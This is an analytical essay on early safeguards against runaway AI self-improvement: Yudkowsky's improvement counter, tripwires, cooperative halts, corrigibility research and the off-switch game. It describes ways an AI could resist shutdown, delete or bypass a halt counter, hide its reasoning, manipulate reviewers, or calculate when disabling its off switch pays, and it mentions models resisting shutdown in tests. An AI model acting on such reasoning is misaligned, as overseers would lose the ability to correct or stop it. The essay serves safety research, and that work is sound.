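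Yudkowsky conceded that a safeguard written for a primitive program may have no effect on what that program becomes. If superhuman thinking emerged from a simple system, he expected it to come from some part that turned out to be able to run any computation. The new system's goals might then operate at a different level from the old ones, much as a program's purpose may be invisible in the individual instructions a chip carries out. He wrote that for a system without real understanding, "nothing can possibly be guaranteed", and he asked only whether there was a chance.

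This lowers e most for primitive programs, where p is already lowest. A brake is more likely to work than a friendly goal system, because it can act while the program is still close to the version its makers wrote. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns of the same difficulty in modern AI, where systems that keep learning after release may change until their original safety tests no longer apply. It concludes that governments should step in before anyone develops potentially dangerous systems.

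A weak safeguard can also make people careless. Suppose disaster follows half of all takeoffs, and the safeguard reduces this to 49 per cent. If the team feels safer and takes more risks, the benefit disappears once p, the chance of a takeoff, rises by just over a fiftieth. A safeguard that reduced the chance of disaster after a takeoff from 50 to 10 per cent would still help unless p rose at least fivefold. False reassurance is therefore most dangerous with weak, makeshift safeguards like the one Yudkowsky proposed.

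He does not seem to have found it reassuring, since he wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent. A team can limit the problem by running only systems that it would have run without the safeguard, though commercial pressure may make that rule hard to keep.

### Working on the wrong design

Safety work done too early may not fit the AI that is eventually built. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, argued that any real AGI based on the institute's future theories would have to depart far from those theories' mathematical origins, and that a proof of friendliness could be wrong.

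In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord set out reasons for starting early and for waiting. People see distant problems less clearly, which favours waiting. But it is easier to choose a field's direction while the field is small, and some work has to happen in sequence, so adding people later cannot make up for a late start. He recommended spending the following decade mainly on setting that direction, building skills and helping the field to grow.

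*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2023) gives a further reason to start early. Work done now can help whenever dangerous AI arrives, but work put off for ten years can help only if it arrives late. The paper argues that people may be neglecting the early scenarios, even though they are relatively unlikely. *Broad Timelines* (Ord) similarly argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates without waiting for certainty.

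The objection has proved partly right about the 2001 proposals. Yudkowsky designed his structural features for a system that derived all its subgoals from explicit goals, which programmers could inspect. Modern language models learn their behaviour in training and contain no explicit list of goals. The change counter applies better to these models, because people can still count changes to a system and stop making them. The most useful early safeguards are probably those that depend least on how the AI will work.

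Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they preferred improving the odds to either throttling development or rushing ahead. They called comparisons between AGI self-improvement and nuclear chain reactions "more poetic than scientific", since nobody had experimented with this kind of self-improvement and it might meet hidden bottlenecks. They still wanted its early stages to go slowly, with people closely involved. They proposed giving the AGI a strong motive to consult people and other AGIs when it changed itself, which they saw as almost the opposite of locking it in a closed environment.

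Goertzel and Pitt also wanted theory and working systems to advance together, so that researchers could revise their ideas about safety at each stage. They advised building AGI sooner to keep the pace manageable. They reasoned that the same ideas would produce slower progress in 2012 than in 2022, because computers and programming tools would be better in 2022. Yudkowsky had also expected a later takeoff to be faster. But a project that starts sooner may reach the threshold sooner, with less safety theory available. Goertzel and Pitt thought that AGI development was then in no danger of getting ahead of work on its ethics. By 2026, AI models were helping to build their successors, and that view was much harder to defend.

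### Early or just in time

The main alternative to early installation is the if-then commitment, a promise to add a particular protection once an AI system has a particular ability, and to delay development or release if the protection is not ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defends this approach as a way to avoid costly protections for models that don't pose the risks those protections address.

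That delay is essential because it gives developers the time they would otherwise have gained by starting early. For a takeoff, however, delaying a product's release is not enough, because the danger may come from development inside the laboratory. The developer has to notice the trigger in time and then stop the system from improving, which is what a takeoff safeguard does. An if-then commitment about takeoff therefore works only if some safeguard of this kind is already in place.

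Even supporters of if-then commitments expect companies to prepare early. One speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* describes them as a roadmap that tells a company what protections it will need by the time each dangerous ability arrives. A second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades and recommends releasing imperfect measures early and improving them through use. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies similar reasoning to early AGI. It prioritizes building and testing safeguards that would let developers correct course if they found they had built a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those they intended.

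A trigger may also come too late. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, predicts that AI will speed up research gradually at first, but warns that this phase may end abruptly in an intelligence explosion. Developers will therefore need to be more prepared than seems natural at the time. A commenter objected that the essay appeared to leave the strongest security until AI was "broadly superhuman", when AI might already have made AI research more than five times as productive. The commenter was worried about theft by hostile states, but takeoff safeguards have the same problem. The critical threshold is not a fixed level of intelligence, so AI could cross it before reaching the level of ability that activates the trigger.

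*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, not wait until it definitely is. It proposes that they act on the commitments they would have made a few years earlier. For example, someone in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI appeared to deceive people, and the post contends that AI models have now done this or come close. But since nobody made that promise, each reader can imagine one that suits their present view. The claim that developers shouldn't wait for certainty is sounder, because the expected-cost argument needs only a probability of danger.

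Waiting for a trigger saves the most when a safeguard is expensive, as security against a hostile state is. It saves very little on a simple counter, which may cost less than the tests a developer would need to decide when to install it.

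## The improvements counter, step by step

Yudkowsky designed his counter around an imaginary program called RSIS ("recursively self-improving system"), which works roughly like Eurisko and makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. An improvement could be creating or improving a heuristic, successfully adjusting a parameter, making a discovery, or any similar event the programmers decide to count.

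In his first version, RSIS pages its programmers, saves its state and shuts down if it makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. A second version counts unreviewed improvements, however long they take to accumulate. A programmer who is satisfied with the system presses a button to approve every improvement at least half an hour old. The half-hour gap presumably stops people from approving changes they have had no time to notice. At a steady 49,000 improvements a day, the first version would never shut RSIS down, but the second would do so early on day two unless somebody approved the changes.

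Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme, so he added stages:

- At 10,000 unreviewed improvements, the programmers get a notice.
- At 50,000, RSIS keeps running but stops improving itself.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. It might get this far because some learning continues automatically.
- At 51,050, an emergency shutdown follows. Yudkowsky added this stage for AIs advanced enough to hold the previous two as goals of their own. The emergency shutdown is ordinary code outside the goal system, in case those goals fail.

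In pseudocode:

```
log = empty list

each time RSIS makes an improvement:
    add the improvement and the time to log
    n = number of entries in log
    if n = 10,000:  send the programmers a notice
    if n = 50,000:  switch off self-improvement, call the programmers
    if n = 51,000:  save and shut down
    if n = 51,050:  emergency save and shutdown

each time a programmer approves the system:
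    delete all entries more than 30 minutes old
    if fewer than 50,000 remain:  allow self-improvement
```

The half-hour gap also creates a speed limit, which Yudkowsky does not mention. At 10,000 improvements an hour, each approval leaves 5,000 in the log, so the programmers can keep RSIS running by pressing the button every four and a half hours. Above 100,000 an hour, more than 50,000 accumulate within the last half hour, and the programmers cannot keep RSIS running however often they press the button.

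### How much time the stages leave

Suppose nobody reviews the system, and its rate of improvement starts at r a day and doubles every T days. After t days, the count is

N = rT(2^(t/T) − 1) / ln 2

The table applies this formula to RSIS, with a starting rate of 1,000 a day. The last two columns show what would happen if the stop at 50,000 failed and growth continued.

| Rate of improvement | Notice at 10,000 | Stop at 50,000 | From 50,000 to 51,000 | From 51,000 to 51,050 |
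|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 days | 50 days | 1 day | 72 minutes |
| Doubles every day | 3.0 days | 5.2 days | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Doubles every hour | 7.4 hours | 9.7 hours | 1.7 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Doubles every minute | 13.3 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 1.7 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

A fixed number of improvements takes less and less time as growth accelerates. With any of these doubling times, the count goes from the notice to the stop in about 2.3 doublings, and from the stop to the shutdown in about 0.03 of a doubling. Programmers therefore have about two days to respond to the notice if the rate doubles daily, but little more than two hours if it doubles hourly, which makes the notice useless if they are asleep.

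To give eight hours' warning when the rate doubles hourly, RSIS would have to send the notice earlier, after about 135 improvements, but normal work reaches that count in just over three hours. A notice triggered by the rate would work better. If RSIS sent one whenever an hour's count reached four times the normal level, it would notify the programmers about two and a half hours into the growth, seven hours before the stop.

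The stop does not depend on anyone being awake, because self-improvement halts unless somebody presses Yudkowsky's button. An emergency button must be pressed to stop the system, and *The “big red button” is too late* argues that people might not get to push it in time and favors continual testing. With Yudkowsky's button, people still have to decide whether to restart the system, but they can take their time if the stop worked. If it failed, the later stages leave them almost no time to act, and five seconds may not even be enough to save a large system.

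This is also why Yudkowsky wanted RSIS to check the count at every improvement. If the rate doubled hourly and RSIS checked only on the hour, the count would be about 31,000 after nine hours and 61,000 after ten, passing the stop and both shutdown limits between the two checks. Checking every time takes almost no computing power.

### Takeoffs the counter would miss

Each improvement adds one to the count, however large it is. Fifty thousand improvements of 0.001 per cent each would together make a program about 65 per cent better, but a single good idea might do as much. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model's accuracy on questions kept aside for testing rose from 20 to 70 per cent after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed itself, a change that Yudkowsky's counter would have recorded as one improvement.

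Yudkowsky admitted that counting would miss a takeoff that showed up only in the quality of improvements. He mentioned a sudden rise in quality as another possible trigger but did not explain how to measure it. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes a system for coordinating AI agents that limits both quantity and quality. Its self-improvement loop stops for human review after five rounds, or after spending three times its budget, and the reward for each round cannot rise by more than 0.15. The reward limit is weaker than it looks, because a change could make the system far more capable than its reward suggests.

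He also admitted that an AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how few changes a modern system may need. It ran for 80 rounds, and its best agent's score more than doubled within those 80 rounds. At its pace of a little under six rounds a day, a limit of fifty normal days' work, like the one for RSIS, would be about 290 rounds. A lower limit would catch more takeoffs but interrupt more ordinary work, and nobody can prove that any particular limit is low enough without knowing where the critical threshold is.

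The log might miss some improvements. Yudkowsky wrote of "invisible" improvements building up in hidden corners of the system and hoped that an inventive AI would point them out to its programmers. This safeguard depends on the AI's cooperation (see "Safeguards that the system itself must accept").

He did not discuss a more basic gap, which is that the counter does not measure computing power. By his own account, the takeoff threshold depends on computing power as well as the AI's skill at rewriting itself. If a project moves RSIS to a machine a hundred times faster, the count stays the same. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes improvements in hardware, learning, code and goals. He argues that small gains at several levels could together produce a mild form of superintelligence, even with diminishing returns at each. A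 20 per cent gain at each of the four levels would roughly double a system's performance if the gains multiplied, but a counter that covered only code would record only one of the four gains.

### False alarms and hurried reviews

The counter can also stop a system that is in no danger of taking off. If 1,000 improvements set off a series with a reproduction number of 0.99, the total eventually reaches 100,000. The count passes 50,000 even though the system is subcritical and its progress will die away on its own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly, so a burst of improvements is usually harmless.

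Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be a false alarm in this sense. He still thought it was better for a program to change rapidly with its programmers present than unsupervised overnight, when they might return in the morning to a system they didn't recognise. This is a good reason to have the counter even if no takeoff ever happens. The stop is also useful for keeping RSIS unchanged during complicated repairs.

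But people may stop taking the alarms seriously. Suppose the counter stops a system twice a year, and one in a thousand of the bursts that trigger it is the start of a takeoff. The team would expect one real alarm every 500 years, and would be tempted to raise the limit whenever the alarms became annoying. If the rate of improvement doubled every year and the team kept resetting the limit to the number of improvements the system now normally makes in fifty days, the rate could rise a thousandfold in ten years without triggering a stop.

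The reviews can also become a formality, which the 2001 text does not acknowledge. Yudkowsky imagined programmers approving the day's changes before they went home, or watching with interest and approving repeatedly as the AI made 10,000 improvements an hour. One person reviewing 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day would have 29 seconds for each. At 10,000 changes an hour, that falls to about a third of a second. If the AI stopped for review after 50,000 changes, one person spending a minute on each would need 104 eight-hour days.

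A team could inspect a random sample instead. If 1 per cent of the changes were harmful, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. If only one of the 50,000 changes were harmful, the sample would include it 0.6 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore reasonable for finding common faults but poor for finding a single dangerous change. Testing the whole system after a batch of changes may be more useful, but the result depends on the tests.

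Mistakes also accumulate over repeated reviews. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes. For the system to keep improving safely forever, the chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while the chances of accepting a good one must add up without limit. If reviewers let through 1 per cent of dangerous changes, then after reviewing a hundred dangerous changes they are 63 per cent likely to have let at least one through. They could avoid this by getting stricter each time, but if they became too strict, the system would stop improving. These conditions apply to a process that never ends. A controlled ascent only has to last until the programmers catch up, so a small error rate may be acceptable if they don't need many reviews.

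### Tripwires and growth tests

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes automatic triggers, which he calls "tripwires", among its methods for limiting what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, from Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, describes them as tests that people run on an AI without its knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. The tests could examine its behaviour, abilities or contents. Developers could also set up a "honey pot", a tempting opportunity that would lead a badly behaved AI to reveal itself. LessWrong's *Tripwire* defines the term more narrowly, to cover only mechanisms that detect signs of misalignment and shut the AI down automatically.

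A test of ability could catch the single large improvement that the counter would miss. If an AI suddenly became able to do the work of a good AI researcher, it would fail the test however few changes it had made. But unlike the counter, the test requires developers to know which abilities are dangerous and how to test for them. The two would work well together, with an ability test after each substantial change and a limit on the total number of unreviewed changes. The Carnegie Endowment now uses the term "tripwire" in a different sense, for a level of capability that activates an if-then commitment (see "How AI developers set thresholds today").

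Grace's guide notes that tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence and don't make it safe to use one fully. This is less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted only a temporary delay, but the programmers still need to know what to do with the time. In the comments on the guide, one reader suggested having the AI halt whenever it was 99.95 per cent sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1 per cent. This counter would measure progress rather than the number of changes, so one large improvement would trigger a halt, as would many small ones that added up to 1 per cent. Doubling the result would take about 70 halts. However, progress on an objective is not the same as growth in ability, and the AI itself would do the measuring.

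*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes a trigger that depends on the AI's goals. The AI's designers would give it the goal of being shut down, but put up barriers that they would remove once it had finished its work. If the AI became able to get past the barriers, it would switch itself off. The trigger would respond to a dangerous ability even if nobody had thought of a test for it, but it would fail if training gave the AI some other goal.

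Jafari and colleagues propose a statistical test of growth. They plot the speed of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and estimate the slope, p, from recent measurements. If p is reliably above 1, they treat this as evidence for the kind of growth that would become infinite at a finite date. To detect a slope of 1 + δ, the number of measurements needed is roughly

m = 6.2σ² / (δ²τ²)

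where σ is the noise in the logarithm of speed and τ is the spread in the logarithm of capability. The 6.2 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the growth. If σ and τ are equal, detecting a slope of 1.5 takes 25 measurements, and detecting a slope of 1.1 takes about 620. With one measurement a week, that would be six months or twelve years.

The test would also pass some systems that anyone would want to stop. If a system's capability doubles every hour, it grows at a rate proportional to its level, so p is exactly 1. The system would become nearly 17 million times as capable in a day, but the test would not count this as a runaway because capability would never become infinite. If RSIS's improvements sped up at the same pace, the counter would stop it within ten hours.

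The two methods also treat missing information differently. With few measurements, the growth test will usually find nothing. Jafari and colleagues accept that result as a certificate of safety if there is also a verified physical limit on growth. Under the counter, a missing review is a reason to stop, which is the safer default.

Their controls are a more useful addition to the counter than their test. They propose limiting a facility's power, slowing its computing jobs and requiring evaluations before work continues. A power limit would restrict computing, which the counter does not account for. They say a system could shut down automatically when it crosses a threshold, but their paper does not detail how the controller would work.

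### What to count in a modern laboratory

RSIS is one program that edits itself in small steps, whereas Burtsev's model covers a whole development process. A laboratory might improve by merging code, training a new model, giving its AI agents better tools or buying more chips. None of these obviously corresponds to an improvement to RSIS.

Training is the hardest kind of change to count. One training run can adjust billions of a model's numbers many thousands of times. If each change to a single number counts as an improvement, the first round of adjustments exceeds the limit of 50,000. If the whole run counts as one improvement, a laboratory that trains a new model every month would take more than 4,000 years to reach the limit. A sensible limit for new models might be one, so that no model helps to train its successor until people have reviewed it.

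Researchers also have to decide whether to count only changes that help. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposals can refer to themselves, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject every false one. Allowing the gate a limited rate of random errors, or hiding it from the system making the proposals, does not remove the problem. A counter can avoid it by counting every change the system keeps, whether or not the change helps. The paper's remedies include time limits, a finite number of proposals and occasional human checks. The last two are close to what Yudkowsky proposed.

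Counting is easier if every change passes through a single point. *Falsifiable Release Gates* describes one such point, a gate that adopts a change only if it produces a strict, verified gain in correct answers. The gate also records where each change came from and lets people undo it in one step. The system proposing the changes cannot edit the gate's criteria. The gate's records could supply the count, and a reviewer who disliked the latest changes could remove them. The researchers checked the gate's rules on all 72 possible combinations of inputs. This is good evidence that the gate follows its rules, but the gate would still make bad decisions if the tests that supply those inputs were wrong.

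With many agents, the count has to cover all of them. A thousand agents could each make 50 unreviewed changes, for a total of 50,000, while separate counters would each show only 50. A shared counter would have to update before each change took effect. If the agents reported only once an hour, they could overshoot the limit, just as RSIS would with hourly checks.

A laboratory would probably need several counts and would stop when any of them reached its limit. It could count code changes no person had read, computing power AI agents had used for their own experiments, and new models put into use since the last full review. It could also track the fall in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks, which is how Burtsev measures capability. This measure would catch one large improvement as well as many small ones, but only after someone had run the tasks again.

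The laboratory would also need to enforce the stop beyond any single program, by blocking new code from its agents, refusing them computers for further training and keeping new models out of its research. A training run already under way is harder to handle, because it may produce a much better model without any new change for the counter to record. The laboratory could let the run finish and keep the model out of use until the review, or pause the run at the last saved copy.

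## Safeguards that the system itself must accept

The improvements counter works only if the program it monitors does not interfere with it. A primitive system such as RSIS adjusts its heuristics and settings without examining the rest of its code. A more capable system would read all of its code, looking for parts to repair or speed up, and would find a routine that sometimes switches off self-improvement and serves none of its goals. Yudkowsky thought the AI might innocently "stomp" the counter, mistaking it for a bug. Hiding the routine would not help for long, because the AI could notice that it had been off for eight hours or had stopped improving.

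Writing the rule more firmly into the code would not help either. Yudkowsky argued that code has no special authority over an AI that can rewrite itself, because a line of code is only evidence that a programmer once thought it was a good idea. Coding a craving for ice cream into the AI would achieve no more than typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream". In both cases, the AI would act on the craving only if it found the reason for it adequate.

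A laboratory can delay the problem by running the counter on a separate computer that the AI cannot change, much like the gate in *Falsifiable Release Gates*. This works until the AI can bypass the access controls or people ask it to maintain the software that enforces them. The request to maintain the software could easily come first, because AI agents already write much of the code in some laboratories. An agent told to tidy up a program might delete an unexplained check, even if it knows nothing about its own inner workings. A comment explaining the check would be an easy precaution.

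### A halt that the AI has a reason to keep

A cooperative safeguard is one that an AI keeps because its own goals give it a reason to. Yudkowsky thought that beyond a certain level of ability, only cooperative safeguards would last, but that programmers could still make them more than token. A sound AI would recommend precautions for another AI that was young, untested and much like itself. It should recommend the same for itself, provided it has no bias in its own favour.

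Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI's goals have gone wrong. A halt causes 1 unit of harm if the goals are sound and prevents 100 units if they aren't. The expected harm prevented is 5 units and the expected harm caused is 0.95, so an AI with sound goals should want the halt even though it is probably unnecessary. Yudkowsky called this kind of agreement between people and AI "unity of will". He expected AIs to judge themselves impartially because self-serving bias is a product of human evolution. His reasoning is less reassuring for a language model, which learns from text written by people who have the bias.

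The safeguard also has to bind a later version of the AI whose judgement may be worse. Yudkowsky considered an AI that comes to believe it should hide its thoughts from its programmers, either because its goals have failed or because the programmers are making a serious mistake that hiding would prevent. He thought the first was more likely and more disastrous. If the first happens once in 100 cases and the second once in 1,000, an AI that expects to want to hide its thoughts one day should conclude that the odds are ten to one that its goals will have failed by then. It therefore has a reason to support a safeguard that it could not defeat later, such as a readable record of its thoughts on storage it cannot alter. If the later AI could waive the safeguard whenever it felt justified, an AI whose goals had failed could waive it too.

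A controlled ascent can work in the same way. In the 2001 design, the AI values self-improvement because it expects this to make it friendlier. But too much improvement without outside guidance might damage its goals, so it uses a counter to compare how much it has changed with how much guidance it has received. When the counter reaches a boundary, the AI values further growth much less.

| Unreviewed improvements | Value of further growth | What the AI does |
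|---|---|---|
| Below 50,000 | +1,000 | Continues to improve itself |
| 50,000 to 51,000 | −100 | Stops work done only for long-term growth and calls the programmers |
| Above 51,000 | −10,000 | Goes into stasis until they arrive |

Yudkowsky gave these values as illustrations and did not derive them, but a simple calculation produces similar ones. Let further growth be worth 1,000 if the AI's goals stay sound, and let it cost 100,000 if they don't. If q is the chance of damage, the expected value is

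1,000(1 − q) − 100,000q

This is +1,000 when q is zero, −100 when q is about 1.1 per cent and −10,000 when q is about 11 per cent. The AI can therefore have good reason to stop while thinking its goals are almost certainly fine. The sudden drops are a simplification, since the real risk would presumably rise gradually.

The first penalty is small enough to let other work continue. A repair worth 300 that happens to involve one improvement is still worth 200 after the penalty. With a penalty of −10,000, hardly any such repair would be worthwhile. Both penalties apply only to further growth, so the AI has no reason to undo its earlier improvements.

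Yudkowsky preferred this to a plain shutdown because the AI keeps running and can help the programmers catch up. The emergency shutdown could stay hidden from the AI, as long as the AI would agree, if it later discovered the shutdown, that it had once been fallible enough to need one.

He noticed a problem with his design. An AI that fully understood why it should slow down would probably be sound enough not to need to. But he thought a less mature AI could accept the request even if it could not work out the reasons on its own. It would need only the fallible goals that the Guidelines recommended and some doubt about its own judgement. The safeguard is most useful for an AI at this intermediate stage.

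He did not discuss whether the AI would try to manipulate the approval process. Approval raises the value of the next improvement from −100 to +1,000. If those numbers act as rewards, the AI gains by pressing reviewers to approve or by recording ten improvements as one. If they represent its beliefs about risk, it gains nothing from a careless approval, because such an approval does not change q. Programmers could not tell which kind of AI they had just by watching it stop at 50,000.

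### Why the halt must end

The halt is meant to protect the benefits of later growth, which a permanent halt would give up. If a review reduced q from 1.1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected value of further growth would rise from −100 to about +900, and the AI would again have a reason to improve. Yudkowsky thought no sound goal system could justify a permanent delay, or a series of temporary ones that the AI put down to "loss of nerve". This is a weakness, because the programmers might have good reasons for waiting that the AI mistakes for timidity, and the AI's judgement would decide the matter.

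The halt also lapses at what Yudkowsky called the Bayesian boundary, the point at which the AI can predict everything its programmers would say. Beyond it, the AI learns practically nothing by waiting for them to speak. Their answer gives it one bit of information if it thinks they are equally likely to approve or object, but only about a hundredth of a bit on average if it is already 99.9 per cent sure which they will do.

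Even then, Yudkowsky thought, the AI would follow the instructions people would have given for valid reasons, including instructions to change its code. He acknowledged that a young AI might wrongly believe it had reached this point. But he expected it to underestimate itself as often as it overestimated itself, and thought a rule to "wait and be sure" would leave a wide enough margin.

The argument accounts for what the AI learns from a review but not for what the reviewers learn. An AI whose goals have drifted might predict perfectly that people would tell it to stop, and not care. Its idea of a valid reason might also have drifted, and then it would dismiss the instructions that could correct it. Programmers therefore need to verify that its goals are sound before it reaches the boundary, because the design does not require it to wait for them afterwards.

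### Goals that protect themselves

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most goals give a capable system reasons to preserve itself and keep those goals unchanged. A system that wants to win at chess can predict that it would win less often if someone gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuart Russell's version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Some current AI models have already resisted shutdown in tests.

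Omohundro's argument implies that, during a controlled ascent, an AI has a reason to preserve the halt through every rewrite if the halt really is part of its goals, and a reason to stop anyone from adding it if it isn't. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later described a typical takeoff as starting with haphazard changes that may shift the AI's values. In his description, those values freeze permanently once the AI is clever enough to guarantee the results of its changes. A cooperative halt would have to survive the haphazard stage, when the AI is least able to protect it.

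In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky tried to design goals that avoid this resistance. A corrigible AI cooperates with people who want to correct it or switch it off. The difficulty is how to score a shutdown. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 0 for being shut down, it has a reason to disable the shutdown button. If it gets 15, it has a reason to make somebody press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. At exactly 10 it is indifferent, and the paper examines a way of adjusting the shutdown score to keep the two scores equal.

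However, indifference does not protect the button. If the button's code uses even a little computing power, an indifferent AI gains slightly by deleting it, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's earlier example might delete the counter while tidying up. An indifferent AI also has no reason to build the button into a successor. Soares and his co-authors wanted an AI that would keep the button and build it into any successor, but they concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

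Two replies from 2025 propose improvements on indifference. Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training AIs to have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. Under further conditions, such an AI chooses as if its actions could not affect when it stops. Suppose an AI scores 10 if it runs to the end and 4 if someone stops it early, which has a 50 per cent chance. Disabling the off switch reduces that chance to 1 per cent but lowers the score by 1 point either way. An ordinary AI's expected score is 7 if it leaves the switch alone and 8.94 if it disables it, so it disables it. Thornley's AI ignores the change in probability. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, it compares 7 with 6 and leaves the switch alone.

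Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* weights deference to people and access to the off switch so heavily that no gain on the task can outweigh them. Yudkowsky's penalty can be outweighed, since an AI would accept a penalty of 10,000 to gain 10,001. Nayebi's guarantees also extend to agents that create other agents, which matters for self-improvement. Both papers prove what follows if an AI has the right preferences, but developers would still have to instil those preferences in training, and the AI would have to keep them as it rewrote itself.

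### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that if an AI treats shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, the best designers could achieve is indifference to it. They suggested that the AI should instead treat a person's decision to press the off switch as evidence about what that person wants.

In their game, an AI is considering an action but does not know the action's value to a person, U. It can act without asking, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the AI off, which yields 0. The AI aims to get the best result for the person.

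Suppose a self-improvement has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for a perfect reviewer who allows only good improvements, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the AI gains 4 by keeping the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is never negative when the person is perfectly rational, and is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

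Real reviewers make mistakes. The table shows how often they can err, on good and bad improvements alike, before the AI does better by acting alone.

| AI's confidence that the improvement is good | Value of acting alone | Value of waiting for a perfect reviewer | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

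When gains and losses are the same size, the AI should wait only if the reviewers are wrong less often than its own best guess. It should accept less reliable reviewers when a mistake would do much more harm than a success would do good. Suppose a good improvement gains 10 and a bad one loses 1,000. An AI that is 99 per cent confident the improvement is good then expects −0.1 from acting alone, and waiting is the better choice until the reviewers are wrong nearly half the time. The case for a cooperative halt is therefore strongest when the AI regards damage to its goals as a very large loss.

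For uncertainty that follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula:

incentive to wait = s²b − |m|c

Here m is the AI's average estimate of U, and s is its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the AI is. The quantity b is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that the reviewer overrules the AI's best guess. With a perfect reviewer and m = 1, cutting s from 2 to 0.5 reduces the incentive more than ninetyfold, from about 0.4 to 0.004. At that point, the loss from even a slight delay could exceed what the AI gains by waiting.

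If reviews become a formality and people approve everything, b and c in the formula are both zero, and so is the incentive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and human mistakes unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of both and finds that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics.

The AI's incentive to wait shrinks towards zero as the AI becomes more certain, which is another form of the Bayesian boundary. Designers might try to postpone this by making the AI doubt itself more than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the AI less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Yudkowsky had already ruled out safeguards that depend on an AI believing something false, because he expected them to fail in the long run.

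The AI may also know things that its reviewers do not. Suppose the reviewers know that only 30 per cent of improvements of a certain kind are good, and they cannot follow the tests showing that a particular one is. They will reasonably block it if the AI asks, so the AI can give them a benefit of 10 only by acting without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that in such cases even an AI helping a perfectly rational person may do best by avoiding the off switch. This is a serious problem for a controlled ascent, in which the AI calls for help because it has moved ahead of its reviewers.

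Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes how a programmer's mistake in specifying what people might want can make an AI confident in the wrong goal, so that it stops treating a shutdown command as useful evidence. Carey therefore wanted shutdown to depend on as little correct code as possible, perhaps one small verified module. This is a good reason to keep an external shutdown mechanism as well as one that relies on the AI's cooperation.

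Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses a similar argument to Yudkowsky's. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, partly because flawed training may have given Claude bad values that it has not noticed. But it also asks Claude to keep to this however confident it is in its own judgement. If training achieved this, the safeguard would not lapse as the AI became more certain. The constitution cannot guarantee that result, least of all in a successor that Claude helps to design.

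### Trusting a successor

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky called it "relatively straightforward" in theory to keep a well-specified goal fixed while an AI modifies itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, describes a serious difficulty in doing this.

They considered an AI that takes an action only after proving it safe. This AI aims to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check all of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things the first AI has not. The first AI therefore needs a general assurance that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. If both use the same proof system, the first AI has to trust that system as a whole.

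A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Call the proof system T and let C be any claim, such as "deleting the counter is safe". Suppose T can prove that C is true if T proves C. Now take a sentence S that states, "If T proves S, then C is true." Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so. Putting this together with S, it proves C.
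2. Since T trusts its own proofs of C, it concludes that C is true.
3. T has now shown that if it proves S, then C is true. This is exactly what S states, so T has proved S.
4. By step 1, T therefore proves C.

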